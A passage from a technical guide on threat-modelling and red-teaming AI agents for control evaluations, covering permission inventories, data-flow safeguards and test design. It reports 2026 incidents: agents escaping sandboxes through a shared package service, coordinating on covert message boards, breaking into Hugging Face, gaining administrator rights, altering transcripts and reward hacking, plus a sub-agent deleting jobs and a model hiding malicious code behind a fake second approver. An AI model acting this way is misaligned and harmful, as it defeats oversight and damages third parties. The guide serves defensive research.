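The same reasoning can also limit what an agent does during a task. ChainCaps, which Jiang and colleagues built, sits between the agent and its tools and tracks where each piece of data may still go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them could go. In the salary example, suppose the salary figures may appear only on the user's screen and the web figures may go anywhere. ChainCaps then allows the summary to appear on the screen but blocks the email. Data can lose permitted destinations as it passes through tools but never gain any, which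 prevents laundering.

It is generally impossible to tell which of the texts a model has read influenced its output, so ChainCaps applies the restrictions attached to everything the model has read so far. This is inconvenient for ordinary work but useful against a hostile agent, which can't remove a restriction by rewording a secret.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models three times each on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks. Depending on the model, 25% to 68% of attacks succeeded without ChainCaps, and at most 4.8% succeeded with it. The models still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks with ChainCaps in place. The researchers deliberately focused the tasks on dangerous combinations, so the 25% to 68% range does not estimate how often ordinary work goes wrong.

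These results assume correct tool manifests, which in this system must state where each tool's data comes from and where it may go. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3%, and only half of the harmless tasks succeeded. For the invented agent, the manifest would have to state that a job's output may contain secrets. If its author thought of the output as ordinary text, ChainCaps would let the credential through. A developer therefore needs much the same knowledge to write a good manifest as a reviewer needs to write good rules.

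ChainCaps also relies on being able to observe data as it moves. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved scripts the agent wrote to run later, data passed between programs inside a shell, or planted instructions. Jiang and colleagues make no claim about covert channels, such as an agent signaling a secret through the timing of permitted requests. An agent with a general shell also needs operating-system or network limits.

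Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft propose a different system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor. It checks the whole set of tools before a session begins, then tracks the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. Each tool has a policy that states, among other things, how sensitive its data may be, whether it sends data out, and which parts of the network it may run in. The system combines these policies by taking the strictest value for each property.

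A threat model has to examine the full set of tools because checking them only in pairs can give the wrong answer. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every two of them share a zone, but no zone allows all three.

The researchers applied the system to every pair and triple of 16 policies, which covered 32 tools. The default mode requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the chain, and it blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode lets tools with different clearances work together but keeps non-public data away from tools that send data out. It blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples.

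These percentages don't measure how many combinations are dangerous. In the default mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed only because the two policies had different sensitivity levels. The default would stop an agent from using a tool for confidential documents together with an internal planning tool, even if neither could send anything out. Schneider and colleagues accept such false alarms because a developer can correct an overly strict policy but can't undo a leak. They demonstrated data tracking with three illustrative scenarios and did not test it against live agents.

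The system also depends on its labels being correct. The catalog classifies the shell as a tool that keeps data internal. That label would be wrong on a machine with an open network connection, and the system could then approve combinations that let data out. Labels like this one need to be checked with the same live probes as the inventory.

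## What recent incidents show about missed permissions

A permission inventory and a set of if-then rules work well on an invented agent because its inventor decides what there is to find. Real agents are a harder test, and in the summer of 2026 developers and testers disclosed several incidents in which agents used access that nobody had intended or thought through. For each incident, a reviewer can ask whether an inventory filled in beforehand would have listed that access.

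### The package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

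The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents often need to install software packages. So OpenAI let the agents use Artifactory, a commercial package service that it hosted itself. Artifactory fetched packages from public registries and passed them on, much like the mirror in the earlier "install packages" example. OpenAI intended this to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable. Some workloads could also read web pages through a service called WebCache, under central controls.

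| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, an internal team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents obtain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| June 27 | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run that is using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
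| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity makes Artifactory unavailable; OpenAI discovers the takeover and rebuilds the service |
| July 7–8 | Cyber evaluations resume, and agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents find leaked Hugging Face credentials and break into the company's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| July 19–21 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it informs Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

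Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the July message board. These 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

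### What a review could have listed

Many research workloads shared the same Artifactory credential by design. Anyone who filled in the inventory field for who else shares a tool would have recorded that agents with unrelated tasks all appeared to Artifactory as the same user.

Those agents could write to the service as well as read from it. They built their first message board with the shared credential, without exploiting any vulnerability. A reviewer could have found this out harmlessly by saving a file from one sandbox and looking for it from another.

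When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, it removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. Within about two days, agents had recreated the message board by writing messages as folder names, which according to METR took only the permissions needed to install packages. METR also understands that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to isolate its users from one another. Agents could see what others were installing even before any of them left a message on purpose. The shared credential was a weakness, but removing it could not isolate the agents while they could still write to the same place.

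Artifactory also had its own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, explains that the connection existed only for downloading packages. It belongs in the inventory's last field, which records what the other end can itself reach. With that field filled in, a reviewer could have seen that the agents' isolation from the internet depended on Artifactory forwarding only package requests.

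On May 26, agents with access to WebCache, a service for reading web pages, used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small application that relayed their requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack, but WebCache had forwarded requests that changed something on someone else's site. A reviewer who recorded it as "read-only browsing" would have been wrong, and a single harmless test against a site the company owned would have exposed the error.

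Leaked credentials are difficult to list because nobody knows how many there are. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access in a public dataset, then posted them for the other agents. An inventory that covers only the keys in an agent's own environment would have missed them. For any agent that can reach the internet, the reviewer could add the entry "any credential that someone has published online" and assume some of them work.

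The last entry concerns persistence. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read. They used both to become administrators again. Because they had not taken part in the original break-in, a reviewer who looked only at these agents' tools and session would have had no reason to expect that they could get administrator access.

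### Unknown flaws

No inventory could have listed the vulnerabilities themselves. The agents found several previously unknown ones in Artifactory that let them gain administrator rights, send requests to outside servers and replace stored content. They found others in Hugging Face's systems. The invented examples in the earlier sections didn't involve such discoveries, so they make a review look more complete than it can be.

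On July 19, agents used an already public flaw in the Linux kernel to get from an Artifactory container to its host machine. A routine check for outdated software could have caught the flaw, but a list of permissions normally would not.

A reviewer who can't name a flaw can still work out what an agent would gain from it. With the if-then method, the reviewer only has to add the fact "the agent controls Artifactory", without saying how, and run the rules again. The first round would have shown that the agent could use the internet connection and change the programs that other workloads fetch from Artifactory. Both consequences appeared in the incident. Beginning on July 9, a workload replaced a trusted program image in the cache with one that agents controlled, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. By July 19, agents had administrator rights over a research cluster and had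 read 956 secrets from a cloud-hosted store.

It is more useful to assume that one service is compromised at a time than to assume that all of them are, which would make almost everything reachable and tell the reviewer very little. Reviewers can start with services that many agents share and that can reach things the agents cannot. If compromising one service is enough to produce a forbidden outcome, only one barrier prevents that outcome. This method still gives only a minimum estimate of what agents could reach, because they may combine several flaws, as OpenAI's agents did.

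The incident also affects how skilled an adversary developers should assume. UK AISI's argument for choosing safeguards to fit a model's known limitations still holds in principle. But developers can no longer take for granted that a frontier model can't find a new vulnerability in commercial software, and they should have recent evidence of that limitation before relying on it.

### Agents that pooled what they could reach

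OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, and a separate inventory for each would have understated what they could do. In the May 12 note, for example, an agent that could not get a file reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have access to it, and asked. Workloads at OpenAI had different network rules, some with WebCache and some without. Once they shared a place to write, an agent with fewer permissions could benefit from those of an agent with more.

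METR found that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task. Some set up automatic reports that kept reaching the board after their run ended. A time limit on each run therefore did not limit the group in the same way.

The threat model therefore treats all agents that can write to and read from the same place as one agent with all their permissions combined. This overstates what any single run can do, but it is reasonable in a control evaluation, where copies of the same model might all be hostile. The developer can avoid the need for this assumption by giving each run its own storage.

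The agents also altered part of the record of their own work. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts that an agent had run one command while appearing to run another. All the cases it saw were small tests, though it could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's description of altered outputs in the transcripts it received. Either way, the component that runs an agent's commands and reports their results belongs in the inventory, with a note on whether the agent can tamper with it.

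### OpenAI's conclusion about indirect paths

OpenAI concluded that denying a workload direct internet access is not enough if the workload can reach and exploit something else that has internet access. It named shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links as possible "transitive paths", the same idea as reachable permissions.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research environment. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed direct or indirect internet access, and their code must run in sandboxes built on virtual machines. Separate network rules apply independently at the sandbox and the cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits. These controls are needed because on July 19 agents used stolen credentials to create network equipment in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed some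 internal systems to the internet. OpenAI based the new design on the assumption that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised.

These changes address the missed affordances well, but they don't remove every shared service. High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service where a workflow needs it. OpenAI also allows some other workloads, case by case, to fetch live pages through the same service. The cached service therefore needs its own record, so that a reviewer can tell who decides what enters the cache, whether a request from a sandbox can cause a new fetch, and whether one workload can see traces of another.

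An inventory also has to reach the people who make decisions. An internal team had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and responders found the board again on June 27. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the messages between agents meant. They fixed the flaw and the credential, but evaluations resumed with a service that agents could still write to. An inventory entry such as "agents use this service to communicate" would have given the earlier observers a place to record what they knew.

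### Sub-agents without permission checks

Anthropic disclosed a quite different case in section 5.2.5 of its August 2026 Risk Report. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging nor automatically monitoring this employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and these were also unmonitored. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people found out about the incident.

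Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. The company now has controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from bypassing permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

The missed affordance was the main agent's ability to start sub-agents with fewer restrictions than its own. A reviewer who tested the main agent would have seen its permission checks working and might have stopped there. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to run the same probes from inside a sub-agent or read the instructions that determined how sub-agents started. Logs would not have revealed it. The inventory should therefore also state which checks and monitors apply to anything an agent can start.

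The sub-agent's account could evidently also delete jobs it should have left alone. If it had been able to delete only jobs it had started, the same mistake would have done much less damage. The incident also comes close to a rogue deployment, although nobody planned it and an old instruction was enough to cause it.

### A connection that the prompt denied

In Anthropic's cyber tests, the missed affordance was much simpler, namely internet access. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth, from January, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open each time. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The same outside partner had built all of the exercises.

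A permission inventory would probably have worked best here. The declared permission was "no internet", but the test environments could reach the whole internet. Trying one harmless connection from inside each environment before the test began would have revealed the difference. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Knowing which environments were connected to the internet would also have helped afterwards. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, but an AI-assisted search missed a set in which Claude did have it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. A dated record of each environment's actual network access could have narrowed the search considerably.

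In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that organizations should not treat this as an ordinary intrusion that spreads from one system to another, because the model had neither reached nor identified those systems. They downloaded the package themselves during normal operation. One was a security company's scanner, which ran the package to check it for malware and in doing so exposed credentials that the model then used.

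A reviewer could not have named those fifteen systems in advance, but could easily have written the general entry: an agent that can publish to a public registry can affect anyone who installs from it.

### Internet access granted on purpose

In UK AISI's July 2026 test, the testers deliberately gave the models internet access and removed the normal safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models between July 25 and 28. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet without anyone directing it to. Of the 19 separate actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

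In the most serious case, the agent mistakenly targeted an open-source project and proposed a change that hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix. It then used a second account it controlled to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. UK AISI's later analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), reports that no harm resulted.

The missed affordance was the ability to create identities and use them to influence people. The entry "Internet access: yes" is accurate, but it doesn't show that an agent on the open internet can register accounts, write to strangers and appear to be several people at once. Here, the project's users depended on the maintainers' judgment to protect them from the agent. A rule that requires a second person's approval also offers less protection if the agent can give that approval from another account it created.

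The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) groups this test with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents because in each a model took actions against real systems that nobody had specifically authorized. The comparison is fair, but the remedies differ. OpenAI and Anthropic had intended a technical barrier, which failed. UK AISI had permitted the connection, so the limit on whom the models could attack depended on their understanding of the task. An inventory alone would not have added a technical limit on targets, but it could have shown the testers that there was none.

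### Cheating, carelessness and scheming

None of these agents appears to have been scheming. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Their reasoning about altering their transcripts concerned the scorer, not people. Anthropic found that the models in its cyber tests were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, but found no concealment and no goals beyond the exercise. The job deletion was probably a mistake. A skeptic could conclude that these incidents resulted from flawed training and careless configuration and have little to do with control evaluations, which assume a model that is trying to do harm.

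The access existed regardless of the agents' intentions, so a scheming agent in the same sandbox would have found the same writable service, with the same internet connection behind it. The incidents therefore add several means to the list that a control evaluation has to cover.

Motive is also hard to establish, even with full transcripts. The connection was open throughout the incidents, but Anthropic's view of the motive changed within weeks. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 generally kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

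Threat models that start from motive can also leave out real harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticizes Anthropic's main misalignment threat model for covering intentional harm but not honest mistakes, and points out that much of the harm at OpenAI was incidental. The job deletion would fall outside such a model, but a list of what the agent can delete would cover it.

The reply has limits, because what an agent can reach depends partly on what it wants. Much of the attack on Hugging Face depended on cooperation among hundreds of agents. METR found that they joined in partly because better ways to cheat would help all of them, and partly from a general inclination to help their peers. Some refused, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. An agent with a private aim might get less help than these agents did, while copies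 of one scheming model might cooperate more closely. We can't tell from these incidents which is more likely.

The cases also cover only the routes that agents tried. OpenAI's agents were looking for flags and information about a scorer. Their success is little evidence of whether they could have falsified safety research or tampered with training data, because they had no reason to look for ways to do so. Several of the incidents were discovered because something broke or an alarm went off. If another agent had used a missed permission without anyone noticing, it would not be among these cases.

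Most importantly for control evaluations, the incidents can't show how well a safeguard would detect an agent that is trying to hide. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it now runs on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But these agents wrote very openly about their plans, and METR found that they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. Anthropic's new monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, even though Anthropic had found no attempt by that model to evade oversight. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to the same conclusion.

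## Turning the threat model into tests

The matrix of harms and the smallest dangerous sets of tools usually produce more claims than a red team has time to test, so the team has to prioritize them.

### Ranking the claims

A claim deserves early testing if the harm would be severe and irreversible and the attack has few preconditions. Each precondition may turn out to be false, so an attack with one is usually more likely to work than an attack with four. The easiest way to account for reversibility is to score severity using only the harm that would remain after repairs.

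A worst-case ranking orders the claims by remaining harm, assuming that every precondition holds. An expected-harm ranking multiplies the remaining harm by the chance that the attack would succeed, which in a control evaluation means the chance of success if the agent tries.

The table applies both to three invented claims about the coding agent. The harm scores are arbitrary points, and the chances are guesses a reviewer might make.

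| Claim | Preconditions and guessed chances | Chance of success | Remaining harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends model weights out through the package mirror | Its jobs can read the weights (50%); the mirror forwards uploads (20%); the mirror's size limit fails (10%); nobody stops the transfer in time (50%) | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| The agent uses a job to get the deployment credential and releases altered software | Jobs can attach the credential (50%); the rule against this fails (20%) | 10% | 200 | 20 |
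| The agent deletes other teams' jobs | Its account can delete jobs it didn't start (90%) | 90% | 10 | 9 |

In the worst-case ranking, the weights come first, then the credential, then the jobs. Nobody can recall copied weights, whereas the company can withdraw a bad release and restart most jobs from saved progress. In the expected-harm ranking, the credential comes first and the weights come last.

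The claim about the weights ranks last only because the calculation treats the four preconditions as independent. Suppose a single flaw in the mirror made it forward uploads and also disabled its size limit. The chance that both preconditions hold could then be as high as 10%, instead of 2%. At 10%, the chance of success would rise to 2.5% and the expected harm to 25, which would move the claim from last to first. A capable adversary looks for such flaws, as OpenAI's agents did in their package service. Expected-harm rankings are therefore least reliable for claims with many preconditions, which they tend to put at the bottom.

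A red team could use the worst-case ranking to decide which claims it must test, and the expected-harm ranking to divide the remaining time. Quick checks can go first, regardless of rank. Testing the deletion claim takes a few minutes and a dummy job that belongs to another account. Looking up where the deployment credential is stored would replace a 50% guess with a fact before anyone builds a test environment.

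### Working back from benchmark errors

A model's mistakes can also help a developer decide which permissions matter. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a three-step method for defense and intelligence agencies. The agency first tests the model on a benchmark, a standard set of questions, that resembles the intended work. For each wrong answer, the agency lists the affordances and permissions the model would need to act on it. The agency then removes those the model would not need to act on the correct answer.

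One example is an assistant that handles classified records. An analyst has uploaded 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and only some of the lines have classification marks. Another analyst, who is cleared only for secret material, asks for a summary. The assistant should propose marks for the unmarked lines, ask a human to confirm them, and leave those lines out of the summary for now. It would be wrong to mark them all as unclassified or to summarize them as they are, since either could reveal top-secret material. It would also be wrong to mark them all as top secret, because that withholds too much.

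Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the assistant would need for the wrong responses. They remove two of these, the permissions to add marks to the notes and to write summaries from unmarked lines. The assistant can still do everything the correct response requires.

The method takes little work, and an agency can start without mapping every affordance. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that it has the usual faults of benchmarks, including bias, lack of realism, gaps in coverage and models that recognize a test. They also assume that something enforces the restrictions, which is hard in their own example. The assistant has to read the unmarked lines to propose marks for them, so it already knows their contents when it writes the summary. Telling it not to use them wouldn't enforce the restriction. The agency would have to split the work and give the session that writes the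 summary only the lines marked secret or below.

The method's main weakness for control evaluations is that it relies on errors, and a hostile model might not make any. The model could answer every question correctly and then choose the harmful action in deployment. Pistillo and colleagues also recommend concentrating on statistically significant errors, which would exclude a rare deliberate one. The method also leaves in place any permissions that both the right and wrong responses need, so the assistant can still read top-secret documents and send text to the analyst, which may be all a hostile assistant needs.

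A red team can avoid the first two problems by working back from every wrong option in the benchmark, whether or not any model chose it. Those options come from people who know the work, so they may include harms that a reviewer starting from a list of tools would miss.

### When a test result carries over

When safeguards hold against a red team, the result carries over to deployment only if the test gave the agent at least as much reach as it will have there and the red team was at least as capable as the model. Extra reach or skill can open new attacks but doesn't close any, so safeguards that stop a stronger attacker with wider reach should also stop a weaker one with less.

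An attack that succeeds in the test may not work in the deployment, because it may have used something the deployment doesn't have. The testers therefore have to check which affordances the attack needed. If it needed one that the deployment lacks, they should remove that affordance from the test and try again, because the red team may have neglected a route that exists in both the test and the deployment.

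Reach includes working time, files from earlier sessions and other agents, which testers easily leave out. Results from testing one agent alone on a package service would not carry over to a service that a thousand agents share. The red team's ability is harder to establish, especially if its members are models that might underperform on purpose. A team of human experts and several different models is safer than one model alone, and it should know at least as much about the safeguards as the deployed model could find out.

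#### A missing credential and a fake service

The claim about the deployment credential shows how a test can go wrong. Engineers build a copy of the cluster for the red team but leave the credential out so that a test agent can't release software. The red team tries 300 times to obtain the credential through a job and fails every time. The team reports that the cluster's rule blocked every attack, but the attempts would have failed even without the rule because the copy didn't contain the credential.

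The rule may not have blocked anything. A job that requested the credential would have failed even without the rule, because there was no credential to attach. The red team's model may also have found no credential and spent most of its attempts on something else. The agent had less access in the test than in the deployment, so the result is not evidence for or against the rule.

The engineers then add a decoy credential with the same name, in the same place and under the same rule. The decoy can give access to a working copy of the deployment service, connected to machines that nobody depends on. This avoids two problems with using a fake service. If the fake service answers every request with an error, an agent that steals the decoy may stop using it, and testers who count only completed releases would record a successful theft as a safe run. If the fake service accepts every request, an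 agent could appear to succeed with an invented key.

The testers could have found these faults before the first trial. Someone who knows the route should switch off the rule and carry out the whole attack by hand. If the attack still fails, the environment is missing something. The manual run is the experiment's control condition, and the claim is its hypothesis. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that UK AISI criticized many scheming tests in July 2025 for lacking both a control condition and a hypothesis.

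Even an ordinary credential can matter. If OpenAI's test environment had lacked the shared package credential, the agents could not have built their first message board the way they did.

### Containing a test with realistic reach

A test that meets the carry-over condition can itself be dangerous, because it gives an attacker the means to do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the real internet in Anthropic's tests because of a misconfiguration, and in UK AISI's tests by design.

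According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers allowed internet access because they were comparing two practice networks and wanted to see what the models could do with the access a capable human attacker would have. The agents also needed the internet to download tools. UK AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope.

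UK AISI's general security monitoring eventually detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. UK AISI is now adding one, along with detailed network controls it already used in its other evaluations, and will require testers to justify internet access each time. It also concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

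Testers can often simulate the external systems an agent would reach instead of connecting it to the real ones. They can replace a public code-hosting site with a private one where staff act as the maintainers, and use a company-owned server as the outside destination. Testers also need a separate outer barrier, because if the limit under test is the only thing between the agent and the internet, a successful attack is a real incident. The outer barrier can have flaws too. In its account of external testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model exploited a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

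A private test network can't reproduce everything an agent could reach on the internet, such as all the leaked credentials or all the strangers it could write to. The red team can still divide a long attack into steps and test each one safely. To test whether the agent could send weights through the mirror, for example, they might check separately whether the agent's jobs can read a dummy file stored beside the weights and whether the mirror will forward a large harmless file to a company server. If a safeguard reliably blocks a step the attack requires, it blocks the attack. If every step works separately, the cautious conclusion is that the whole attack would work, even though nobody has seen it happen.

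### How much behavior depends on the setting

The carry-over condition applies to what an attacker can achieve, not to how often a model misbehaves of its own accord, since a small change in the setting can raise or lower that rate considerably.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced the lighter, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models with a production scaffold and system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT scaffold in one part of its report and to the Codex scaffold in another, and it doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the prompt.

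This helps ordinary users, but a control evaluation shouldn't count it as a 100-fold safeguard, because a hostile model could ignore the prompt. Any part of the scaffold that blocks actions does count, so the red team should test it separately, with a model that is trying to get past it.

The agents' behavior also depended on their tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. According to METR, the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had a task that was impossible to complete as intended.

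Agents were also more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget, which let them write more reasoning before finishing. OpenAI had given some of them a far larger budget than its products allow. These observations come from one incident, and agents with harder tasks probably also worked for longer, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

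A false belief can change what agents do. Within hours of starting the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags they were supposed to capture. They kept going because the ExploitGym paper had led them to expect the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had never implemented that check, but METR found that attempts to get around it led to the attack on Hugging Face.

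A test plan should therefore include tasks that the agent cannot finish and reasoning budgets at least as large as the deployment's. If every task has a legitimate solution, the agent has little reason to look for another way. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, also recommends testing what an agent does when something blocks its task or a tool fails.

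Anthropic has compared different models in the same setting. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

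The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, and it came despite a strong incentive to escape, since a model that didn't escape would fail most of the tasks. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real settings harder to predict. The low rate also doesn't show what Mythos 5.2 is capable of, so a red team should study the successful escapes from any model.

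Anthropic found a similar pattern when it recreated parts of its own cyber incidents. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from the 30% figure.

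### What no failures in *n* trials proves

The red team repeats its 300 attempts with the decoy credential and a working copy of the deployment service, and again none succeeds. This time the result is valid, but it does not show that the safeguard never fails.

Suppose that each attempt independently has the same probability *p* of success. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the testers set the chance equal to 5%:

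(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. For 300 attempts with no successes, the 95% confidence upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts would be less than 5%.

A bound of 1% may be too weak for a busy system. If an agent attacked in each of 10,000 sessions, a 1% success rate would mean about 100 successful attacks. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a successful attack. Ten of the models that Lynch and colleagues tested never covertly sabotaged the work, but with only 20 runs each, the result for any one model is compatible with a true rate of up to 14% in that scenario.

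The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble a random sample of the ones in the test, but an adversary has no reason to choose at random. Suppose the red team tried 30 strategies ten times each, and only one of them ever works, with a 10% success rate. That strategy would fail in all ten of its trials about 35% of the time, and the team would report an upper bound of 1% based on 300 failures. A hostile agent that recognized the best strategy would succeed in one attempt out of ten. Ten failures in ten trials of a single strategy support an upper bound no lower than 26% for that strategy.

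An adversary can also choose when to act. The safeguards may be weakest when the on-call engineer is busy during a release, which might happen in one session in 1,000. At that rate, there is a 74% chance that none of 300 ordinary sessions would include it. An agent that can also tell tests from real work could wait for a real session, and then no number of ordinary trials would reveal the problem.

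Real results with no failures have the same limits. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of research sabotage in four models. Reporting on later tests that included Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI cautions that it cannot rule out models undermining safety work, because models may recognize that they are being evaluated and its tests cover only a limited number of scenarios.

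Testers can reduce the problem by starting runs from the moments that matter instead of waiting for them to occur. In UK AISI's July test, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, the model began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Replays also let testers change one fact at a time. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, UK AISI edited the summary from which the model resumed to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often.

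A control evaluation can use the same technique for safeguards. The red team could begin each trial with the release already underway, the engineer busy and the agent holding whatever the earlier steps of the attack would have given it. The team could then use most of its trials on the few strategies that look most promising. The resulting bound would cover fewer situations, but they are the ones a hostile agent would choose. If the safeguard is a fixed rule, such as the cluster's ban on attaching a secret, the red team would learn more from trying a new kind of request than from repeating an old one, because the rule will presumably treat identical requests alike.

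### Reporting coverage

Readers of a test report need to know which claims the red team tested, which it ruled out from the inventory, and which it never reached. A short entry for each claim is enough. For the coding agent, part of the report might look like this:

| Claim | What the red team did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A job obtains the deployment credential | 300 attempts with a decoy, using 30 strategies; the attack worked by hand with the rule off | No successes; upper bound of 1% across this mix of attacks and 26% for any one strategy |
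| The agent deletes other teams' jobs | One attempt on a dummy job | Succeeded; no limit exists |
| Weights leave through the mirror | The mirror forwarded a large harmless file; nobody tested whether jobs can read the weights | Partly tested; assume it is possible |
| Jobs give the agent wider network access | Compared the network rules for jobs with the agent's own and probed both | Ruled out while the rules match |
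| Bad code gets past the reviewing engineer | Nothing, because no engineers were available | Untested |

The report should also record who or what played the adversary, its reasoning budget, and every difference between the test environment and the inventory. A void test leaves the threat untested, however many trials it included.

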